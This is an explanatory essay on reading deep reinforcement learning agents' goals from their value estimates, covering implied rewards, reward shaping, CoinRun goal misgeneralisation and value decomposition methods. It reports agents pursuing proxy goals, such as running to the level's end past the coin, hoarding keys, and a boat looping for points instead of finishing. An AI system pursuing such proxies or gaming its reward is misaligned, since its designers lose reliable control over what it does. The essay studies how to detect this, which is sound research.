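Suppose a Pong agent has learned to follow its opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The question of what it is trying to achieve has at least three answers. Its training reward is 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. Its expected outcome at a given moment might be winning the current rally. Its behavioural goal, meaning the aim that best predicts what it does in new situations, is to keep the two paddles level. In ordinary play, keeping the paddles level wins rallies and therefore earns reward, but it no longer does so reliably when the opponent stops moving.

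### From the highest value to a goal

The argument for reading an agent's intentions from its Q-values is that Q-values estimate future reward and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

A deep Q-network agent is designed to take the action with the highest Q-value, apart from the occasional random action. Only the order of the Q-values within a state affects this choice, so many different sets of Q-values lead to the same behaviour. Training aims to make each Q-value match the expected return from its action, but trained networks often overestimate returns, and their estimates can be far off in unfamiliar states.

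Even if both premises held exactly, it wouldn't follow that Q-values reveal what the agent is trying to achieve. A Q-value of 0.9 predicts an amount of reward but doesn't identify the event that will produce it. Accurate predictions in familiar states also don't determine what the agent will do in unfamiliar ones.

### Working back to the training reward

According to the Bellman equation, a Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging it gives the reward:

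R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here R(s,a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and E averages over the states that may follow. Take again the three-state chain with γ = 0.9, where quitting pays 1 and going on pays nothing until state 3, where it pays 2:

| Action | Q-value | Discounted value of next state | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on from state 1 | 1.62 | 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 | 0 |
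| Go on from state 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0 |
| Go on from state 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Quit from any state | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula recovers every reward, but only if the inspector knows the discount factor. Using 0.8 instead of 0.9 would make the first two moves appear to have rewards of 0.18 and 0.2.

The inspector also has to know the dynamics, meaning which states follow each action and how often. Suppose going on from state 2 reaches state 3 only half the time and otherwise ends the game without a reward. Its Q-value is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9. An inspector who saw only a move to state 3 would calculate a reward of 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9, and one who saw only the game end would calculate 0.9. The true reward is the average of the two, 0. In an Atari game, the inspector can estimate this average by repeatedly restoring a saved state and taking the same action.

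*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that exact Q-values determine the average reward for every state and action if the dynamics and the discount factor are known. They do not determine how the reward varies with the next state. If an action sends the ball left or right with equal probability and earns an average reward of 1, the reward might be 1 in both cases, or 2 for left and 0 for right.

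This matters when the game changes. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the dynamics differ, the original Q-values put no limit on the average reward in the new game. For example, rewards of 496 for left and −494 for right also average 1 when left and right are equally likely. If the probability of left rises to 0.6, the same action earns 100 on average. Knowing that training clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 would rule out such extremes.

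In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) trained a Q-function on expert demonstrations that contained no rewards, then calculated the implied rewards using a version of the formula for policies with some randomness. On standard benchmarks, these rewards correlated strongly with the real ones.

### Errors in the implied reward

A real network's Q-values contain errors, so the implied reward is off by the error in Q(s,a) minus γ times the average error in V(s′). The size of this difference, known as the Bellman error, depends on whether the two errors match. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) studies it for value functions that evaluate a fixed policy. A uniform overestimate nearly cancels out, as it does in the training error. But if each value is 1 too high or too low at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 1.

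In Breakout, hitting a brick earns a reward of 1, and the published value estimates are around 17. If the network overestimates one Q-value by 0.5 and underestimates the next state's value by 0.5, the implied reward is 0.995 too high. Errors of about 3 percent in the values can therefore make it look as if the ball hit a brick when it didn't. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) learns rewards from the same formula, and clips and rescales them to keep training stable.

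In familiar states, the implied reward adds little, because training pushes it towards the actual reward, which an inspector can easily record directly. A correct implied reward also doesn't show that the values are correct. Fujimoto and colleagues give the example of a data set with a single move between two states, in a game where every reward is 0. Values of 99 and 100 fit this data perfectly, because 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, but both true values are 0. In their experiments, value functions trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had smaller Bellman errors but less accurate values than those trained with a periodically updated target.

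### Different values, same behaviour

An inspector can recover much less about the reward from the agent's behaviour alone. An agent that always continues in the three-state chain might receive a reward of 2 at the end, or 20, or a small reward at every step.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe potential-based reward shaping, which changes the rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that is 0 at the end of the game, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. This lowers every optimal Q-value in state s by Φ(s), because the added γΦ(s′) makes up for the lower value of the next state. The order of the actions in each state therefore stays the same.

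With potentials of 0, 1 and 2, the chain looks like this:

| State | Original reward for going on | Shaped reward for going on | Original V(s) | Shaped V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Shaping also changes the rewards for quitting to 1, 0 and −1. In both versions, the best policy is to continue in every state, and the action gaps are 0.62, 0.8 and 1. But the value rises in one version and falls in the other. Someone who saw only the two value traces could easily think they came from agents with opposite prospects.

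Other kinds of bonus do change behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its destination. If each move in the right direction also gains a bonus of 3, the bicycle scores more by riding in circles than by going to its destination, because a move forward and a move back give a net gain of 1 point. Potential-based shaping would subtract the 3 points on the move back.

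An error that shifts all the Q-values in a state equally leaves the agent's choice unchanged, but it acts like a potential with the opposite sign. If the error varies in size from state to state, it distorts the implied rewards.

Plotting only the differences between Q-values would remove this error, but it would also remove the information that separates the two versions of the chain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the advantage function, Q(s,a) − V(s), isn't enough to tell a reward from a shaped version of it, even when the dynamics are known.

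Economists have a similar problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that a standard economic model of such choices is mathematically equivalent to one used in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour. One classic remedy is to assume that the reward for one action is already known in every state. In the chain, knowing that quitting gives a reward of 1 would be enough. Shaping changes that reward to 1 − Φ(s), which equals 1 in every state only if every potential is 0.

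### The coin at the end of the level

Even a perfectly recovered training reward may not describe what the agent does in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

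Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

The team compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view, to find out what it had learned to associate with high value. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

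This result shows that inspecting values can mislead as well as inform. In a normal training level, the value would rise as the agent approached the coin, so an observer could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent was after the coin. The images without a coin reveal the error. Saliency maps were less decisive, because although they highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the maps alone could not rule out some influence from the coin.

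In another test, the team let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. An agent that followed the critic should have stopped there or turned back. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic and the actor had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the critic valuing reaching the wall and the actor moving right.

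The critic's values would therefore have helped an inspector predict that the agent would ignore the coin, but not where it would stop. It's less clear that "move right" is a goal in any strong sense. Training levels ended at the coin beside the wall, so the actor had no experience of the other side. It may simply have kept taking the action that had always worked.

### How often the agent finds the coin anyway

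An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 percent. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level they show, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

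Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents hit the coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents were much less likely to run past it in the tests. More random placement helped further. But a little variety in training isn't always enough. In a maze game, the team trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents kept going there after the cheese had moved. When the team spread the cheese over a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

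Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for Aligned AI, tried to resolve the ambiguity without new rewards. Their proprietary algorithm used images from the changed levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. Both fit the original training data, so choosing between them required information from outside that data. A person chose the coin reward, and after training on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of the levels.

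### The same test on a deep Q-network

Langosco and colleagues did not test deep Q-networks, which have no separate actor that could disagree with the values.

V(s) could still peak at the wall while the agent walked through it, because the agent compares actions within a state, not V(s) between states. Suppose the Q-values just before the wall are 9 for "right" and 8 for "left", and V(s) on the other side is 5. The agent goes right, and its value estimate drops from 9 to 5. With γ = 0.99, the implied reward for this step is 9 − 0.99 × 5 = 4.05, although the game gives no reward.

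Training would reduce this contradiction if the agent visited both states often, but the agent never got past the wall in training. An unexplained implied reward can therefore be a sign that the values have become unreliable. It also shows why a trace of V(s) alone is a poor guide to the agent's next move. To test for coin-seeking, the inspector can put the coin behind the agent and check whether "left" gets the highest Q-value.

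The training levels would be equally ambiguous for any learning algorithm. Q-values based on the end wall fit those levels as well as Q-values based on the coin. A deep Q-network might still learn about the coin, since different methods can lead agents to rely on different cues. But the results from Pong, where DQN agents failed against an opponent that stopped moving, give little reason to expect that.

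### A prediction that acts as a goal

Some would object that a value function is only a prediction and can't be a goal. Fujimoto and colleagues treat value functions as estimates of how well a given policy will perform. Such an estimate can be accurate even for an agent that presses buttons at random and isn't pursuing anything.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents collect keys to open chests, and only the chests bring a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an accurate value estimate would rise whenever the agent picked up a key. That rise would reflect the expected reward from the chest the key could open, and wouldn't show that the agent valued keys for their own sake.

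The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. They appeared to treat collecting keys as a goal, although in training keys were only a means to a reward.

The reply to the objection is that a prediction functions as a goal if the agent acts on it. Raising a deep Q-network's estimate for "left" far enough makes the agent go left, whereas raising a critic's estimate after training doesn't affect what the agent does. An agent also doesn't need a separate component that represents its goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically would take a long list of weights, but describing it as wanting to win is simple.

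Q-values matter to the agent's behaviour, but they don't settle which goal it is pursuing. A Q-value combines how rewarding outcomes are with how likely they are. An agent that heads for the empty end of a level may value the end itself, or it may value coins and wrongly expect to find one there. Either could produce the same Q-values. A deep Q-network has no separate models of the rewards and the dynamics that an inspector could examine individually.

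The formula for the implied reward also can't distinguish an agent that values reaching the wall from one that values coins and wrongly expects to find one there. It uses the game's real dynamics, so a false expectation of a coin shows up as a reward for reaching the wall. Changing the game is more informative, because an agent that values coins should turn towards one that is clearly visible. Langosco and colleagues' agents often ran past the coin, which is evidence that they weren't just mistaken about its location, provided the network can recognise a coin away from the wall.

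### Measuring goals from behaviour

Several researchers have tried to define goals by how well they predict behaviour. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires when that helps predict what it will do.

Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of how a system moves through a small grid with four coloured balloons. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes, while a "device" follows fixed reactions to its last move and whatever is in front of it. The researchers start with equal odds and update them with Bayes' rule. A path straight to a balloon was about 900 times more likely under the agent explanation, and running in circles strongly favoured the device explanation.

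Langosco and colleagues use this method to define goal misgeneralisation. They applied it to artificial paths in a grid where the goal had moved. The method assigned a 99.99 percent probability of coming from an agent to a path that led straight to the goal's old location, and about 7 percent to one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. It could therefore distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, though the team didn't apply it to the CoinRun networks.

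*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some randomness, than by guessing uniformly. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so the MEG is 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always moved towards the cheese and 0 if it moved at random.

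The score depends on which goals the researcher considers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed if its own actions count as the goal. The score also depends on the situations in the test. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same moves, so they would receive the same score. Separating them requires levels where the coin has been moved.

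Another difficulty is that weak players may pursue a goal and still fail to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's abilities first, then changes the layout of a grid without changing its difficulty. It also uses probes to study the agent's internal representations.

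Researchers disagree about whether there is an objective fact about what an agent is trying to achieve. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no behavioural or internal test can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. An inspector doesn't need to settle this dispute to ask which description better predicts what the agent will do when the coin moves.

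Without playing whole games, an inspector can begin to tell whether a deep Q-network agent is trying to get the coin or reach the end of the level. They can place the agent and the coin at many positions, compute the Q-values for each screen and draw an arrow for the highest-valued action. If the arrows point toward the coin wherever it is placed, "get the coin" is the better description. If they keep pointing to the right, "reach the end" predicts more of the agent's choices. Open stretches of a level make the clearest test, since an agent may have to move away from the coin to get around an obstacle.

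## Value estimates that show which rewards and events are expected

A Q-value of 3 in Ms. Pac-Man could represent 3 from pellets, or 8 from pellets and −5 from a likely collision with a ghost. A Q-value of 0.9 in Pong could represent a certain point ten decisions from now, or a 95 percent chance of immediately winning a point and a 5 percent chance of immediately losing one. Several methods replace the single number with a set of smaller predictions so that an inspector can tell such cases apart.

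### What a trained Q-function leaves out

Yau, Russell and Hadfield's *What Did You Think Would Happen?* proves that an inspector cannot, in general, work out these predictions from a network that is already trained. The counterexample is a game without discounting, in which the agent first goes up or down. Either move leads to a state where the better action gives a reward of 2 and the worse one gives 1. Both opening moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, and an inspector can't tell from the starting state's value of 2 which route the agent will take.

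The proof needs a task with several equally good policies. Without such ties, an inspector who can restore a saved game could follow the highest Q-values and watch what happens. That would show what the agent does now, but Yau and colleagues want to know which future states the estimate was based on during training. In blackjack, they trained one agent normally and another on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because its estimates gave too much weight to going over 21, an error that simulating new games would not reveal.

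Their solution is to learn a second quantity alongside Q, the belief map H(s,a). It has one entry for every pair of a state and an action, which counts the expected future visits to that pair, discounted like rewards. After each step, the algorithm moves H(s,a) towards

1_(s,a) + γ H(s′,a*),

where 1_(s,a) is a map with a 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the best-rated action in the next state. This is the Q-learning update with visits in place of rewards.

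The map is consistent with Q if multiplying each entry by the reward for its state-action pair and adding up the results gives Q(s,a). In the three-state chain with γ = 0.9, the map for going on from state 1 has entries of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for going on from states 1, 2 and 3. Only the last of these moves has a reward, which is 2, so the Q-value is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, as before.

If both tables start at zero, they stay consistent after every update, so the map shows what a Q-value is based on even when the Q-value is wrong. In a simulated taxi task, the maps at first overlaid several possible routes, then narrowed to the shortest one as the taxi approached its goal. In one state, the map for the second-best action showed that the taxi would get stuck.

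The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, because they start from random weights. Atari games also have far too many states for a map with one entry per state, unlike the taxi task, which has 500. Yau and colleagues suggest instead mapping a few concepts that people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess.

### Splitting a value by the source of the reward

If the designers can write the reward as a sum of named parts, the network can learn a separate Q-value for each part c. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train each one towards

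r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺),

where a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q-value in the next state. All the parts therefore describe the same future behaviour. The team proves that with tables, each part converges to its correct value.

An earlier method uses a different target. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a network with one output head per part, and each head can learn from its own maximum:

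r_c + γ max_a′ Q_c(s′,a′)

The parts can then predict rewards from incompatible futures. Suppose an agent stands next to a treasure, and some gold worth 10 lies further away. Taking the treasure earns 15 and ends the game. If the agent waits for one step, the treasure head predicts 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, the value of taking the treasure on the next step. The gold head predicts, say, 9.5, the value of going for the gold instead. Waiting therefore appears to be worth 24.35, so the agent waits and then faces the same choice again.

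Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this in a small grid world. The agent with independent heads stood below the treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. The separate values showed an extra prediction of gold for every action except taking the treasure, which explains the behavior. Their method learned the best policy, and its separate values were close to the exact ones.

They also trained agents on Lunar Lander, where the designers had added shaping rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The shaping rewards accounted for most of the differences between Q-values, and the rewards for landing and crashing accounted for very little. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the landing reward has little effect on the agent's behavior, because shaping can change the values completely and leave the best policy the same, as it did in the three-state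 chain.

Splitting the value estimate into parts also exposed a training fault. In the agent with independent heads, some parts had large positive values even though their only possible rewards were penalties. The team traced the fault to the optimiser, which had produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. A plot of the total value would probably have hidden the fault.

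A comparison of two actions becomes hard to read when it has many parts. The team therefore looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If one action is better by 4 for pellets, 3 for fruit and 1 for power pellets, but worse by 5 for ghosts, then pellets and fruit are enough to explain the choice.

An agent can play well even if the parts of its value estimate are misleading. The hybrid architecture scored 25,304 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 2,311 for DQN, although it was given the positions of the objects and a good deal of other knowledge about the game. An earlier version had trouble finishing levels because the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed those for eating when only a few pellets were left. Van Seijen and colleagues found this by studying the agent's routes, but a plot of the two totals should show it directly.

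### Splitting a value by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52. Split by time, they look very different:

| Decision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
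| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The network learns such a list by shifting it one place at each step. The target for the first entry is the reward the agent just received. The target for every later entry is γ times the preceding entry in the next state's list, under the best-rated action. The final entry covers all rewards after those in the earlier entries, and the entries add up to the Q-value.

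Towers and colleagues added this to DQN agents that others had already trained on Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained a new network to imitate each agent and then let it continue learning. This took about seven hours per run on one graphics processor, and the new agents played about as well as the originals. However, the explanations describe the new network, and its predictions may differ from the original's in some states.

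In one Breakout state, the new agent predicted a reward about every 15 decisions. Clipped rewards in this game are either 0 or 1, so each prediction can also be read as a probability. A list of such predictions could help settle whether the value of 17 in the published Breakout trace includes the tunnel's rewards several seconds ahead. But the agent's list covered only 40 decisions, less than three seconds, before a final entry that combined all later rewards. If rewards arrive steadily and γ is 0.99, that final entry holds 67 percent of the value. Letting each of the other entries cover five decisions would reduce this share to 13 percent.

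In Seaquest, the team compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brought a reward sooner than waiting did, but after those rewards the two lists were nearly the same. This fits the game's small action gaps.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict events instead of rewards, and their method works on a finished policy. It learns the expected discounted number of times an event will happen within the next h steps, for every h up to a limit. The target is

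o + γ Q_(h−1)(s′,a′),

where o is 1 if the event happens now and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the policy takes next. Subtracting the prediction for h − 1 steps from the one for h steps, and removing the discount, gives the probability of the event at a single step. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the method uses new experience as well as the policy.

One test used a taxi that can run out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would refuel first and pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later. A trace of V(s) might differ between the two states, but it wouldn't show that the plan had changed.

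The predictions were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001. But explaining why the taxi didn't go another way requires predictions for actions the policy would not choose, and for those actions the largest error in a drop-off probability averaged 0.44 over ten runs.

### Showing the range of possible returns

A Q-value is an average return, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two actions with the same average can carry very different risks. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, train a network called C51 to predict the probability of each of 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. The agent still chooses the action with the highest average return.

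To compute a training target, the algorithm takes the next state's distribution under the best-rated action, multiplies each possible return by γ and adds the reward. The result usually falls between two of the 51 values, so the algorithm divides that return's probability between them. For example, a reward of 1 followed by a possible return of 5.2 gives 1 + 0.99 × 5.2 = 6.148. The algorithm assigns 63 percent of the return's probability to 6.0 and 37 percent to 6.4.

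An accurate distribution would distinguish the two situations that could give a Q-value of 0.7 in Pong. It would have a single peak at 0.7 if the point were certain, or peaks near 0.82 and −0.82 if the rally were risky. Bellemare and colleagues show a real example from Space Invaders, where firing too early would eventually lose the game. The agent assigned a substantial probability to a return of 0 for the three actions that included firing, but not for the safe actions.

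These distributions describe randomness in the game and in the agent's play. They don't measure how confident the network should be in an unfamiliar state. A wide curve is also weak evidence of risk, because the team found broad, bell-shaped distributions even in games with almost no randomness, which they attribute to repeated rounding between the 51 values. C51's range is fixed, so it treats every return above 10 as 10 and could not represent the Breakout value of 17.

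C51 trained at about 75 percent of DQN's speed but played much better, with a median score of 178 percent of the human baseline, compared with 79 percent for DQN. An agent trained to score well can therefore also provide distributions to inspect. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) plots such distributions to explain the choices of a risk-averse agent.

### Expected features

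Successor features are a more compact relative of the belief map. The designer describes each step by a short list of features f, such as "ate a pellet" or "touched a ghost", and the network predicts the discounted sum of each feature. Its target is

f + γ ψ(s′,a*),

where ψ is the list of predictions. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the same weights turn ψ into the Q-value. An inspector can then see which events the network predicts, including events that bring no reward.

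The hybrid architecture's Ms. Pac-Man agent worked in a similar way. It learned nearly 1,800 predictions about reaching particular places in the mazes and multiplied each by the reward for the object there (10 for a pellet, −1,000 for a ghost). But the predictions were for a Ms. Pac-Man moving at random, so they helped the agent choose well without forecasting what it would do. An inspector therefore has to check which policy a prediction refers to.

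Methods also differ in whether the agent uses the predictions to choose actions. Ruggeri and colleagues describe a 2021 design by Lin and colleagues in which the network first predicts outcomes the user has chosen and then computes its Q-values from those predictions, so changing a prediction can change the action. Deleting a belief map would not affect the agent's play, because the Q-function does not use it.

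In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) attribute the value of the current state to its features without predicting future events. They approximate a DQN's V(s) in the taxi task by a weighted sum of 19 features, use this approximation as a potential for reward shaping, and repeat. A second version also weights pairs of features. Averaged over ten runs, "the passenger is in the taxi" had the largest single weight, and they interpret it as a subgoal. This interpretation may be too strong, since any accurate value estimate should rise once the passenger is on board and the final reward is closer.

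All ten runs with the simple version learned the task, as did nine runs with the version for pairs and eight with ordinary DQN. Differences this small could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues also tried a version of the task with fewer rewards, and it did not work well.

### The looping boat, taken apart

Consider again the boat that collects a reward of 1 every ten decisions and never finishes the race. Ten decisions before its next reward, accurate predictions with γ = 0.99 would look like this:

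| Kind of estimate | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|
| Plain Q-value | 9.46 |
| Split by source | 9.46 from targets, 0 from finishing |
| Split by time, 40 decisions | A reward of 1 after 10, 20 and 30 decisions, then 7.0 from everything later |
| Possible returns | One peak at 9.46 |
| Expected features | 9.46 discounted target hits, 0 finishes |
| Belief map | All 100 discounted visits in the same ten states |

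The zeros for finishing are the clearest sign of trouble. Even the Q-value of 9.27 for steering towards the finish line would come entirely from targets. The split by time would look much the same for a good player in a game with regular rewards. The single peak rules out a gamble. C51's usual range would be slightly too narrow, however, because the value reaches 10.46 just before each reward.

### Choosing the parts and checking them

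An inspector sees the zero for finishing only if someone made finishing a separate part of the reward before training. In an Atari game, the agent receives score changes without labels, so the designers have to work out the source of each change from the screen or the game's memory. When the reward is a program, a language model can help. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives the model the reward function's code and asks for a version that returns each named part separately. Checking that the parts add up to the original reward at every recorded step is a simple safeguard.

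*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* builds the same idea into a broad class of actor-critic methods to help designers find out why training has failed. In these methods, the parts explain the critic's value estimate, and only indirectly the actor's choice of action.

Some evidence suggests that people benefit from seeing values split by source. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a 2019 user study, found that the split contributed to people's understanding of an agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* found significant benefits from both decomposed values and video clips. The studies of belief maps and of splits by time illustrated their methods with examples but did not test them on users.

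The parts can be wrong, just as the Q-value can, and their errors can cancel out. If the true values are 8 from pellets and −5 from ghosts, a network that predicts 10 and −7 still predicts the correct total of 3. The inspector can check the parts against returns, as with ordinary Q-values, but needs a separate return for each source of reward.

Parts of a value estimate that are accurate in familiar states can mislead in new ones. In CoinRun, the coin was the only reward, so splitting the value by reward source would attribute the high value at an empty end wall to the coin. A prediction of whether the agent will touch the coin might be just as misleading, because the network could have learned to use the wall as its cue. Moving the coin and comparing the prediction with what the agent then touches would expose the mistake.
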